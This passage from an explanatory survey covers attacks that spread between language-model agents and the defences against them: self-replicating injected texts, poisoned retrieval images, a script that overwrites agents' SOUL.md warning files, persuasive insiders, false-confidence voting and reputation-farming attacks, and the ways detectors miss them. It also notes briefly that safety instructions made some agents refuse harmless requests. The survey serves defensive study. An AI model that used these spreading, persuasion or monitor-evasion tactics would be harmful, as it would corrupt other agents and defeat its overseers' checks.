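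They argue that a self-spreading attack has to ask openly to be passed on. In every attack text they managed to evolve, the infection soon died out unless this request was explicit and central. The warning describes the request, so an attacker who hides it to get past the warning also makes the text less contagious.

This is a good argument, but the search behind it was fairly weak. It covered one model, and Kimi K2.5 was not the best attacker available. The same search had failed to make the file-deleting text spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents even without a warning, but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found a version that worked when the researchers gave it the same task. They did not report using Claude Code against the warning. As with most defences in this field, nobody has yet tested the warning against a determined attacker who adapts to it.

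*Thought Virus* shows that a bias can spread between agents without an explicit request to pass it on. The researchers biased one agent towards a concept by putting apparently unrelated text in its input. In networks of six agents, the bias weakened as it spread but persisted throughout the network. Warning agents about requests to pass something on would not help them detect this kind of attack, because it contains no such request.

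Ordinary software can also do the copying in an attack. On their imitation of Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues used an installation script that replaced the SOUL.md file of any agent that ran it. With Gemini 3 Flash, this attack spread from one agent to the next about 60% of the time. The agents in that test had no warning, but the script would have deleted any warning stored in SOUL.md. Storing the warning where neither the agent nor the programs it runs can change it would avoid this.

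Finally, the order agent could pass on a false refund rule as routine information, with no request to repeat it. The warning's simple test would not catch this. A payment agent told more generally to be suspicious might refuse, but it would probably also refuse more of the genuine refunds.

Training can make the model itself resistant, so it doesn't need a separate protective text. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it always had the warning. When they evolved texts to attack it, they could rarely get even the first, deliberately infected agent to accept one. But a company that builds on someone else's model can't add such training itself, and the shop can't choose which model the courier agent runs on.

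### A cure that spreads between agents

A written warning is also less useful against the altered picture in *Agent Smith*, which exploited the software that chose what an agent remembered. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed fighting it with another picture that spreads the same way. Only a few agents need to run the defence, so it could help in a network where most agents belong to other people.

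It works in four steps:

1. A defended agent receives the malicious picture from an infected one and produces a harmful answer.
2. A language model checks the defended agent's answers and flags this one as suspicious.
3. The defence makes a "cure", either by changing the pixels of the malicious picture or by starting from a harmless one. The retrieval software ranks the cure above the malicious picture, but the cure leads to normal answers.
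4. The defended agent shares the cure in its conversations. Agents that receive it tend to retrieve it instead of the malicious picture, and share it in turn.

An agent stays protected until newer pictures push the cure out of its album. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a cured agent converts an infected partner, and $\eta$ the chance that an infected agent converts a cured one. Under some simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that the infection eventually disappears if

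$$\epsilon > \eta.$$

They tested the method on 128 agents, four of which ran the defence. Without the defence, the share of agents misbehaving at one time reached 99 to 100%. With it, the peak was 55 to 78%, and the share fell to about 3% or less by round 50. But 84 to 92% of the agents had been infected at least once by round 32, so with only four defended agents, the method was much better at helping agents recover than at preventing infection. With 16 defended agents, the peak fell to nearly 40%.

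The check in the second step did not need to be very accurate. A single check missed 12.5% of harmful answers, but a defended agent usually saw the malicious picture several times and had further chances to catch it.

Wu and colleagues also let an attacker obtain the cure and use it to build a stronger malicious picture. The second outbreak was much smaller than the first. They argue that the defender has an advantage, because a cure only has to rank highly, while a malicious picture must do that and also produce harmful answers. So for any malicious picture, the defender should be able to find a cure that ranks at least as high. However, the new picture can infect agents before the defender sees it and finds a cure.

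The cure also depends on the weakness that the attack exploits. If developers fixed the retrieval software so that altered pixels no longer gave a picture priority, the attack would lose its main way of spreading and the cure would be unnecessary.

A more practical drawback is that agents may keep retrieving the same one or two cures. Wu and colleagues admit that this can make their conversations monotonous. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, argued in May 2026 that this is a basic flaw in any shared cure, because it replaces one picture that everyone retrieves with another. They measured the variety of retrieved pictures by entropy:

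$$E = -\sum_I P(I)\log P(I),$$

where $P(I)$ is the share of retrievals that return picture $I$. If every agent always retrieves the same picture, $E$ is zero. If they retrieve ten pictures equally often, it is about 2.3.

Over 64 rounds, agents protected by Cowpox kept 41 to 60% of the total entropy of an unattacked system, compared with 27 to 29% for agents without a defence. Cowpox therefore recovered only some of the lost variety.

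The evidence that the agents' answers also became uniform is weaker. Ma and colleagues measured how widely the conversations varied in meaning. The average score with Cowpox was between 0.47 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for the system without an attack. The conversations stayed about as varied as usual but shifted towards different subjects.

Ma and colleagues propose cleaning each agent separately. Before an agent talks to anyone, it simulates conversations in which it plays several characters. If the characters keep retrieving the same picture and giving similar answers, the agent is probably infected. It then removes its newest picture, or finds the malicious one by repeatedly dividing its album in half. In their tests, no more than 5.47% of agents ever became infected, whereas with Cowpox the figure was often close to 100%. The agents kept all of their retrieval entropy with LLaVA-1.5,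 the main model in the tests, but only 54% with InternVL2.

Cleaning has drawbacks too. In a separate test, it removed 97.7% of the malicious pictures but deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones. Simulating four characters roughly doubled the running time. Every agent also has to run the procedure on itself, so it is not an option for a defender who controls only four of 128 agents.

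## The case for outvoting faulty agents

Warnings and cures still leave some agents infected. Supporters of voting accept that some agents will always be faulty and try to design a group that reaches the right result anyway. Several agents do the same job, and the group acts on what most of them report.

Suppose five assessor agents each examine the complaint about the kettle and vote on whether to pay. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 94% of the time. If an attacker controls one assessor and makes it always vote the wrong way, at least three of the four honest ones have to be right, which happens 82% of the time. If the attacker controls two, honest assessors are still the majority, but all three have to be right, which happens 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss.

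This example assumes that every agent counts the same votes. A Byzantine agent can prevent that by sending a "pay" vote to one agent and a "refuse" vote to another.

### Three generals and four

Lamport and colleagues reduced this problem to a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. They looked for a procedure that ensures all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and, if the commander is loyal, that they obey the order he sent.

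With three generals, one traitor and no signatures, no such procedure exists. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 sees the same two messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) explains informally that if two of three parties accuse each other without proof, the third can't decide whom to trust.

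A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of his three reports. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports, one from the commander and one from his loyal colleague. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay his orders accurately, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision, retreating if there is no majority.

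In general, a group of $n$ participants can tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones without signatures only if

$$n \geq 3f + 1.$$

The proof for larger groups builds on the case of three. Suppose six generals could cope with two traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of two, and a single traitor among them would control only two of the six parts. The procedure for six would therefore let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

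Their procedure needs far more messages as the number of traitors rises, because the lieutenants have to relay reports about reports. The last round alone takes 6 messages for four generals and one traitor, 120 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors.

### What signatures change

If generals sign their messages, three of them can cope with one traitor in the group. Each lieutenant shows the other the signed order he received. A traitorous lieutenant can't forge a loyal commander's signature on a "retreat" order. If a traitorous commander signs two different orders, both lieutenants see both orders and know he is a traitor. They then follow the same fallback rule, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues proved that a longer version of this procedure works for any number of traitors.

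The procedure requires a lieutenant to know when no more orders will arrive. There must therefore be a known limit on how long a message takes, and the generals' clocks must roughly agree. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) covers networks where a limit exists but nobody knows it, or where a known limit holds only from some unknown moment on. In both cases the group again needs $3f+1$ members, even with signatures.

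A group of $n$ members needs $n \geq 3f+1$ to tolerate $f$ faulty ones if a silent member may be either faulty or slow. Because $f$ members might never reply, the others can wait for only $n-f$ replies before they act. Any two sets of $n-f$ members share at least $n-2f$ members, and at least one of these must be honest, or the two sets could support different decisions. This requires $n-2f > f$, or $n \geq 3f+1$. With three members and one traitor, the only shared member may be the traitor, who can sign "attack" for one set and "retreat" for the other.

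A company that uses signatures to tolerate more faulty agents therefore has to set a firm deadline for replies. Language models can take seconds or minutes to answer, so a short deadline would exclude honest agents that are slow to reply, and a long one would slow every decision.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The classical results guarantee that honest participants agree, but not that their conclusion is true. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless value, and that their procedures only ensure that every nonfaulty processor uses the same value. If the courier agent falsely reports that the kettle broke in transit, five honest assessors who rely on its report may all vote to pay.

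The result for signed messages allows any number of traitors because it only concerns whether the loyal generals receive the same orders. If two of three assessors are malicious, signatures ensure that the payment agent and the shop's accounts agent see the same three votes, but the two malicious votes still win.

Majority voting also works best when all non-faulty participants give the same answer to the same question. Two honest language models may give different answers, unlike two working processors running the same calculation. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents from different vendors debated questions from six public benchmarks. When the agents disagreed, the majority often overruled one that had the right answer.

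The number of faulty agents may also change during a vote. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical limit assumes this number is fixed, but an infection can spread. A group of seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine members, but not if those two infect a third. An attacker might also exceed the limit by adding false identities, and agents that share a model may make the same mistakes.

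### Scoring answers without a leader

Some voting systems for language models have a leader that proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject. A malicious leader can waste a round, and several in a row can waste many. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) proposed DecentLLMs, a system without a leader. Worker agents answer the question separately, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.

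The system combines the evaluators' scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$s_i = \arg\min_z \sum_k \lVert z - A_i^k \rVert.$$

Here $A_i^k$ is the list of five scores that evaluator $k$ gives answer $i$, and $s_i$ is the combined list. With a single criterion, $s_i$ is the ordinary median of the evaluators' scores. If three honest evaluators give an answer 16, 17 and 18 and two malicious ones give it 0, the average is 10.2 but the median is 16.

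DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park estimate that a system that accepts the leader's answer with two thirds of the votes would get 64 right, and one that needs a simple majority would get 50. They didn't run those systems, but assumed that the leader would propose an answer of a particular rank, such as the middle one for the simple majority. The size of the advantage depends on that assumption.

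The researchers tested resistance to malicious evaluators on a single question. Eight honest evaluators scored answers from ten workers, one of them malicious. The researchers added malicious evaluators that gave the malicious worker full marks and everyone else zero. With up to six of them, the system chose a correct answer. With seven, it chose the malicious worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still a majority.

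The median protects the result best when honest evaluators give similar scores. In an earlier run on the same question, their total scores for one wrong answer ranged from 49 to 100, and that answer finished ahead of two correct ones. The attack was also easy to spot, because the malicious worker inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. The evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, while the workers ran on much smaller models, so the test doesn't show how well agents can judge others of similar ability.

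### Weighting answers by confidence

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), which gives more weight to agents that are more confident in their answers. They reported success with six of seven agents faulty (85.7%), while the classical limit for seven participants is two.

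It has two steps. First, each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours and adopts the answer of a more confident one. The system then chooses the answer $r$ whose supporters $\mathcal{A}_r$ have the highest average confidence,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_r|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}_r} C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is the confidence of agent $i$. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie. Despite its name, the method therefore isn't a majority vote, and one agent with a confidence of 0.95 can defeat six with 0.9.

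The researchers measured confidence either by asking the agent for a number between 0 and 1 or by training a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right. When every agent could communicate with every other, with the classifier, all seven agents reached the right answer on every question, both in mathematics and in judging whether a request was safe to answer. When the agents were asked for their confidence instead, the share with the right answer rose from 70% to 90% in mathematics, but only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions.

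The faulty agents in these tests were weaker models that followed the procedure and tried to answer correctly, not attackers. In the version that asked for a number, the honest agent used GPT-4o mini and the six "Byzantine" ones used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Since 70% of the agents started with the right answer in mathematics, the weaker ones must have been right at least 65% of the time, even if the honest agent was always right.

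The researchers used only ten questions per subject, which they chose to separate the strong model from the weak one. In the tests with the classifier, exactly one of the seven agents was right at the start, and the classifier had to pick it out. That ability is useful, but the tests measured it only on these selected questions.

The results therefore don't contradict the classical limit, which has to hold even when participants lie in the most damaging way possible. The classifier also needs access to the internals of every agent's model, so the shop couldn't use it on the courier agent and would have to rely on whatever confidence that agent reported.

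### An agent that lies about its confidence

A malicious agent can report a confidence of 1.0. If six honest assessors each vote against a refund with a confidence of 0.9 and a malicious one votes for it with 1.0, the first step of CP-WBFT makes all six change their vote.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this attack and proposed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), a method that ignores the confidence agents report. Each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers and its own from 0 to 1. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that scored below its own, and reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. The designer sets $F$ to the number of faulty neighbours the system should tolerate. For example, an agent that gives its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 would discard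 only the last if $F=1$, and the last three if $F=3$.

SAC adapts an older method for networks that exchange numbers, such as sensor readings. In the older method, each participant discards the values furthest above and below its own. SAC discards only low scores, because a high score is no reason for suspicion.

Discarding messages can also cut a network in two. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside it. They prove that if no agent has more than $F$ faulty neighbours, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The guarantee covers only scores, so an agent can still keep a wrong answer that it finds convincing.

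The researchers compared the two methods in groups of seven agents over six rounds. Most groups had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker, which gave a weak model's answers with a reported confidence of 1.0. The tests with GPT-5.6 Sol used four strong agents and three attackers. The table gives the results when every agent could communicate with every other.

| Questions | Strong model | One strong agent alone | Majority with CP-WBFT | Majority with SAC |
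|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

CP-WBFT performed poorly even with the newest model, which confirms the objection. The results for SAC are harder to interpret because the attack relied on false confidence scores, which SAC does not use. SAC therefore only had to reject a weak model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this kind of attacker.

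In these four tests, SAC did about as well as a single strong agent but needed many more model calls (91 for seven agents over six rounds). However, a user may not know which agents are strong or honest, and an agent chosen at random would have been right only 54 to 70% of the time. In another test, with smaller models on 500 mathematics problems, the group scored 74%, compared with 68% for its strong members.

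SAC depends on how well agents judge answers. An overconfident agent may give its own mistake a high score and discard correct answers from other agents. Some systems instead weight agents by past performance, but as *MiniRep* (2026) points out, a malicious agent can answer honestly until it has a good reputation and only then attack.

### Failing to agree on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents a seemingly easier task. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of these numbers, with no reason to prefer any of them. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

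Without any malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with all agents on the same valid number. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Telling the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered the rate for Qwen3-14B from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. Peigné and colleagues found a similar side effect when their safety instructions made agents refuse harmless requests.

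Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents could propose any number and give false reasons, but they had to send everyone the same message. The researchers report that even one made consensus collapse. The honest agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number.

With one, two or three Byzantine agents, these groups were within the classical limit. But that limit describes what is possible with a suitable procedure, and these agents were given no procedure for choosing a number and had to work one out through conversation. In the runs without attackers, a line of ordinary code that picked the lowest number proposed would have produced agreement in the first round. The experiment tested only two small models from one family and one malicious strategy, with 25 runs for each setting, so it is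 weak evidence of how well today's strongest models would do.

### Why the results differ

CP-WBFT appeared to withstand six faulty agents in seven, while one in nine was enough to disrupt the number game. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Agents can check each other's working on a mathematics problem, and those that reason correctly reach the same answer without negotiating. In the number game, 17 is no better a choice than 32, so the agents have to coordinate, and one that keeps proposing new numbers can delay agreement indefinitely.

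The shop makes both kinds of decision. The question of whether the kettle arrived broken has a correct answer, and several agents might help to find it. The choice between two equally good depots to collect the kettle is arbitrary, so the shop would do better to use a fixed rule than a discussion.

The experiments also used different attackers and different measures of success. CP-WBFT's faulty agents were meant to help, while those in the number game were meant to prevent agreement. Zheng and colleagues counted a round as a success if the group's chosen answer was right, whereas Berdoz and colleagues required every honest agent to hold the same number. In one CP-WBFT test, a weak agent was at the centre of a star-shaped network. Only 29% of the agents finished with the right answer, but the group's chosen answer was right every time.

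### A persuasive insider

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) tested the same kind of attacker in a number game and a debate. Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B worked with one insider, a smaller model the researchers had trained to persuade. In the number game, the honest agents had ten rounds to agree on a position between 0 and 20. In the debate, they answered difficult multiple-choice questions and could change their answers over three rounds.

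The researchers tested CP-WBFT, SAC and the older W-MSR, which discards extreme values. In the debate, they also tried adversarial training, using examples of the attack to train the honest agents to give the same answers they would have given without it.

| Defence | Number game, no insider | Number game, with insider | Debate, no insider | Debate, with insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 14.0% | 68.9% | 25.4% |
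| W-MSR | not applicable | 23.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 13.8% | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 25.1% | 13.7% | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | not tested | not tested | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The figures for the number game are the share of games in which the honest agents agreed, and those for the debate are the share of honest agents with the right answer. SAC made agreement on a number less likely even without an insider, perhaps because agents using it have to judge which answer is correct, and the number game has no correct answer.

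The debate results show that a skilled attacker can mislead a group even when the task has a correct answer. One faulty agent in four is within the classical limit, and the researchers excluded the insider's vote. Yet the majority of the three honest agents was right only 25.6% of the time, compared with 69.1% without the insider. The insider succeeded by changing honest agents' minds before they voted. This can't happen in the classical problem, because a loyal general follows the procedure whatever a traitor tells him.

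One way to avoid this is to collect the agents' answers before they talk to each other, as DecentLLMs does with its workers. But the agents then can't learn from each other's correct reasoning. Limiting which agents can communicate may also help. In the number game, the insider had no effect when it could communicate with only one other agent.

Adversarial training worked far better than any of the filters and also protected the agents against another team's persuasive model. But it makes each agent more resistant without changing the method of voting. Ju and colleagues also didn't retrain the insider against the new agents or any of the other defences.

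## The case for detecting infected agents and cutting them off

The persuasive insider in Ju and colleagues' debate did its damage by talking to the honest agents before they voted. If the system had identified the insider after the first round and blocked its messages, it would have had much less chance to persuade anyone. Supporters of detection want a monitor to do this automatically. They argue that an infection spreads along the channels between agents, so a monitor that watches those channels can find the infected agents and isolate them.

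Researchers draw these channels as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line between each pair that can exchange messages. *NetSafe* (2025) found that the shape of the graph affects how far an attack spreads, and larger and more densely connected systems were more vulnerable. Attacks reduced task performance by 29.7% in a star, where one central agent connects all the others.

### From messages to removed links

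Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector that many later ones copy or use for comparison. It works in four steps at the end of each round of conversation:

1. A text-embedding model converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector gives each agent a vector based on what it has written so far, and each link a vector based on the messages sent along it.
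2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that write to it.
3. The network converts the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The detector removes the outgoing links of every agent it flags. These agents can still read messages in the next round, but nobody receives theirs.

The update in the second step is

$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\left(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij}) : j \in N(i)\}\right).$$

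Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is agent $i$'s vector after $l$ updates, $e_{ij}$ is the vector of its link with agent $j$, and $N(i)$ is the set of agents that write to it. The function $\psi$ combines a sender's vector with the link's vector, AGGR merges the results for all senders, and COMB merges them with the agent's own vector. An agent's vector reflects its direct contacts after one update and those contacts' own contacts as well after two.

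The researchers train the network on conversations in which they chose the attackers, so they know the correct label for each agent. In the shop, a false refund rule in one message from the order agent might look routine. But if the orchestrator's messages then start to resemble that message, the detector can consider both agents' messages.

Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly, which includes honest mistakes. With GPT-4o mini agents in a chain, 29% got common-sense questions wrong before exchanging any messages. After three rounds under attack, the figure was 46% without the detector and 28% with it. The detector therefore stopped the spread but left the ordinary errors. It also worked in groups much larger than the eight agents it was trained on, reducing the share from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

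However, the detector made the results worse in all four network shapes when attackers tried to make Claude 3.5 Haiku agents misuse their tools. In a star network, for example, the share rose from 17% to 25%. This may be because removing links also removed honest messages that would have corrected the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the detector identifies an attacker.

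### Infected agents keep spreading the attack

Infected agents can continue the attack after the detector silences the original attacker. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a defence that dealt only with the original attackers with one that also dealt with the agents they had infected. After three rounds, leaving the infected agents alone raised the attack success rate by 30% for attacks through tools and 11% for attacks through memory. Under the defence that dealt only with the attackers, the rate also continued to rise between the first and third rounds.

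The INFA-Guard detector gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. An attacker is malicious from the start, whereas an infected agent starts out honest and then changes. To tell the two apart, the detector uses the agent's latest message, the difference from its previous one and the average of all its messages so far. It also uses different parts of its network for early and late rounds.

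The detector then checks whether the scores make sense together. If infection spreads only through messages, every infected agent must have a neighbour that is an attacker or is itself infected. During training, the detector incurs a penalty for each agent that appears infected but has no suspicious neighbour:

$$P_{\text{inf}}\,(1-\max P_{\text{atk}})^2\,(1-\max P_{\text{inf}}')^2.$$

$P_{\text{inf}}$ is the agent's infection score, and the two maxima are the highest attacker and infection scores among its neighbours. An agent with an infection score of 0.8, whose neighbours score no more than 0.1 on either measure, receives a penalty of about 0.52. If one neighbour has an attacker score of 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01.

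The same rule applies when the detector is in use. The detector treats an apparently infected agent as a false alarm if the agent has no flagged neighbour, is more than two links from any known attacker and has a score that isn't rising. Otherwise, the detector also flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour.

INFA-Guard leaves links in place. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. It keeps the infected agents but has a language model rewrite their replies to remove malicious content.

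Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, altered instructions made some agents argue for wrong answers. Tool attacks were meant to make agents use their tools for harmful purposes, such as stealing data. Memory attacks put false records into an agent's memory so that the agent would pass on conclusions based on them. The table shows the share of agents behaving maliciously or wrongly after three rounds in randomly connected networks.

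| Attack | GPT-4o mini, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
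| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

INFA-Guard did at least as well as G-Safeguard in every test. A third defence, AgentSafe, restricts the information each agent can see. It did better than both against tool attacks on Qwen3, with a rate of 0.3%, but barely helped that model against prompt injection.

Part of INFA-Guard's advantage may come from GPT-4o, which rewrote the replies and was also instructed to give the correct answer. In the tests with GPT-4o mini, this meant that a stronger model answered some of the questions, while G-Safeguard had no such help. Replacing attackers works best when the agents are interchangeable, since a copy of the shop's order agent couldn't do the courier agent's job.

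### The agent that never changes its mind

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how one agent can win over a group without hiding instructions in its messages. It only has to keep insisting on a wrong answer. They used a model that the social scientists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people's opinions change in groups:

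$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}b_j(t)\Big].$$

Agent $i$ starts with belief $s_i$ and holds belief $b_i(t)$ in round $t$. Its attachment to its initial belief is $\gamma_i$, the weight it gives to its current belief is $\alpha_i$, and its trust in agent $j$ is $w_{ij}$.

Suppose two honest agents think a refund claim is false and a malicious one insists that it is true. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the honest agents start at 0 and the attacker stays at 1. In each round, the honest agents give half the weight to their own current view and a quarter to each of the others, with no extra weight on their initial belief. They reach 0.25 after one round, 0.44 after two and 0.94 after ten. Because the honest agents keep adjusting and the attacker never does, the group can settle only on the attacker's view.

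If the honest agents give 20% of the weight to their initial belief ($\gamma = 0.2$), their beliefs stop at 0.5. A larger $\gamma$ protects them further, but it also makes them hold on to honest mistakes and reach agreement less easily.

This equation described the behaviour of language models well, although they don't calculate their opinions with it. Abedini and colleagues had agents running on six models report, over ten rounds, how likely they thought each answer was. The fitted equation accounted for 85 to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question.

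The attacker's position mattered as the equation predicts. The researchers put one attacker in each group of six agents and used questions that the honest agents could all answer correctly without it. The attacker's average success rate in turning right answers into wrong ones was 65% at the centre of a star, 33% when every agent could write to every other, and 24% at the edge of a star. In the shop, the orchestrator is at the centre.

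The attack was generally less successful with eight agents than with four, which seems to conflict with *NetSafe*'s finding that larger systems are more vulnerable. But Abedini and colleagues always used a single attacker, so each extra agent diluted that attacker's influence. A larger group may not be safer if the number of attackers also grows.

### Trust scores as partial isolation

The equation suggests that reducing $w_{ij}$, the trust in the attacker, would limit the attacker's influence without silencing it completely. To do this, Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner give the agents ten test questions with known answers. Each agent's trust score was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. The system attached the scores to the agents' messages and told recipients to rely on the scores more than on a simple majority.

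An attacker can defeat this defence by answering the test questions honestly, much as a malicious agent can build up a reputation before it attacks. The researchers therefore also tried updating the scores on a random 20% of the later questions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No trust scores | Test questions only | Test questions only, attacker cheats | Test questions and random checks, attacker cheats |
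|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores made every group more vulnerable to a cheating attacker than having no scores, because the honest agents had instructions to trust the attacker. Random checks undid much of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than without scores. The attacker knew when the test questions would come, which the researchers describe as the worst case.

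However, the scores depend only on the answer an agent gives before it hears from the others. An attacker could therefore answer correctly at first and argue for something else later. The method also needs questions with known answers. The shop could use claims it has already settled, but an agent that lies only about one customer's refunds would pass.

### False alarms

Suppose the shop's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise about 209 alarms, only nine of them genuine. If the shop isolated an agent after every alarm, it would soon run out of agents to process refunds.

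Published tests often provide little evidence about this problem. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in always labelling the three highest-scoring agents as attackers, so it would flag three honest agents in a group with no attackers. According to *CatchBench* (2026), researchers have evaluated the main graph-based detectors on attackers they planted themselves, but not on harmless failures such as an agent using outdated information.

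Agents commonly make errors without any attacker, even with recent models. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) recorded agents solving chains of puzzles with no attacker present. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and about 20% of the actions used to test detectors were wrong. The 25 detection methods they tried relied heavily on labelled examples, and accuracy varied with the agents' model. Errors that set off later errors were among the hardest to detect, so a monitor may flag an agent that repeats a mistake and miss the agent that first made it.

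If the only aim is to block a false statement, it may not matter whether it is malicious. *BRA-Audit* (2026), which studies where to place a limited number of checks, counts an agent as "malicious" whenever it produces corrupted information, whatever the cause. But the shop would correct an order agent that misread a receipt, and revoke the key of one that was working for a thief.

Isolating an agent makes a system less able to complete its tasks, even when the agent really is compromised. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which systems that isolated suspected agents completed 83% of their tasks, compared with 97% for a method that tried to repair them.

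### What a monitor misses

Graph-based detectors are usually designed for agents that all act in rounds, so the monitor can examine the whole group after each round. The shop's agents act whenever they have something to do. Xu and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector flags every compromised agent and no others. The graph-based detectors averaged 0.72 when agents acted in rounds but only 0.38 when they didn't.

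The researchers' own detector, AcMAS, doesn't need the graph. It compares the internal activity of an agent's model, $h_i$, with the average activity in normal runs, $\mu$:

$$\delta_i = 1 - \cos(h_i, \mu).$$

If $\delta_i$ exceeds a threshold, AcMAS flags the agent and shifts its internal activity back towards the average. It scored 0.94 with rounds and 0.93 without them. But like CP-WBFT's classifier, it wouldn't work on the courier agent, whose model the shop can't inspect.

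The shop can't see the courier agent's conversations with other agents at the delivery company either. Yang and colleagues point out that no defence can reliably detect an interaction it can't observe. But a monitor with a wider view may have only coarse records, and it gathers sensitive information in one place.

Shared files create a problem for INFA-Guard's rule about neighbours. If the payment agent picks up a false refund rule from the case file, the agent that wrote that refund rule may never have sent the payment agent a message. The detector could then treat a real infection as a false alarm or wrongly flag a neighbour.

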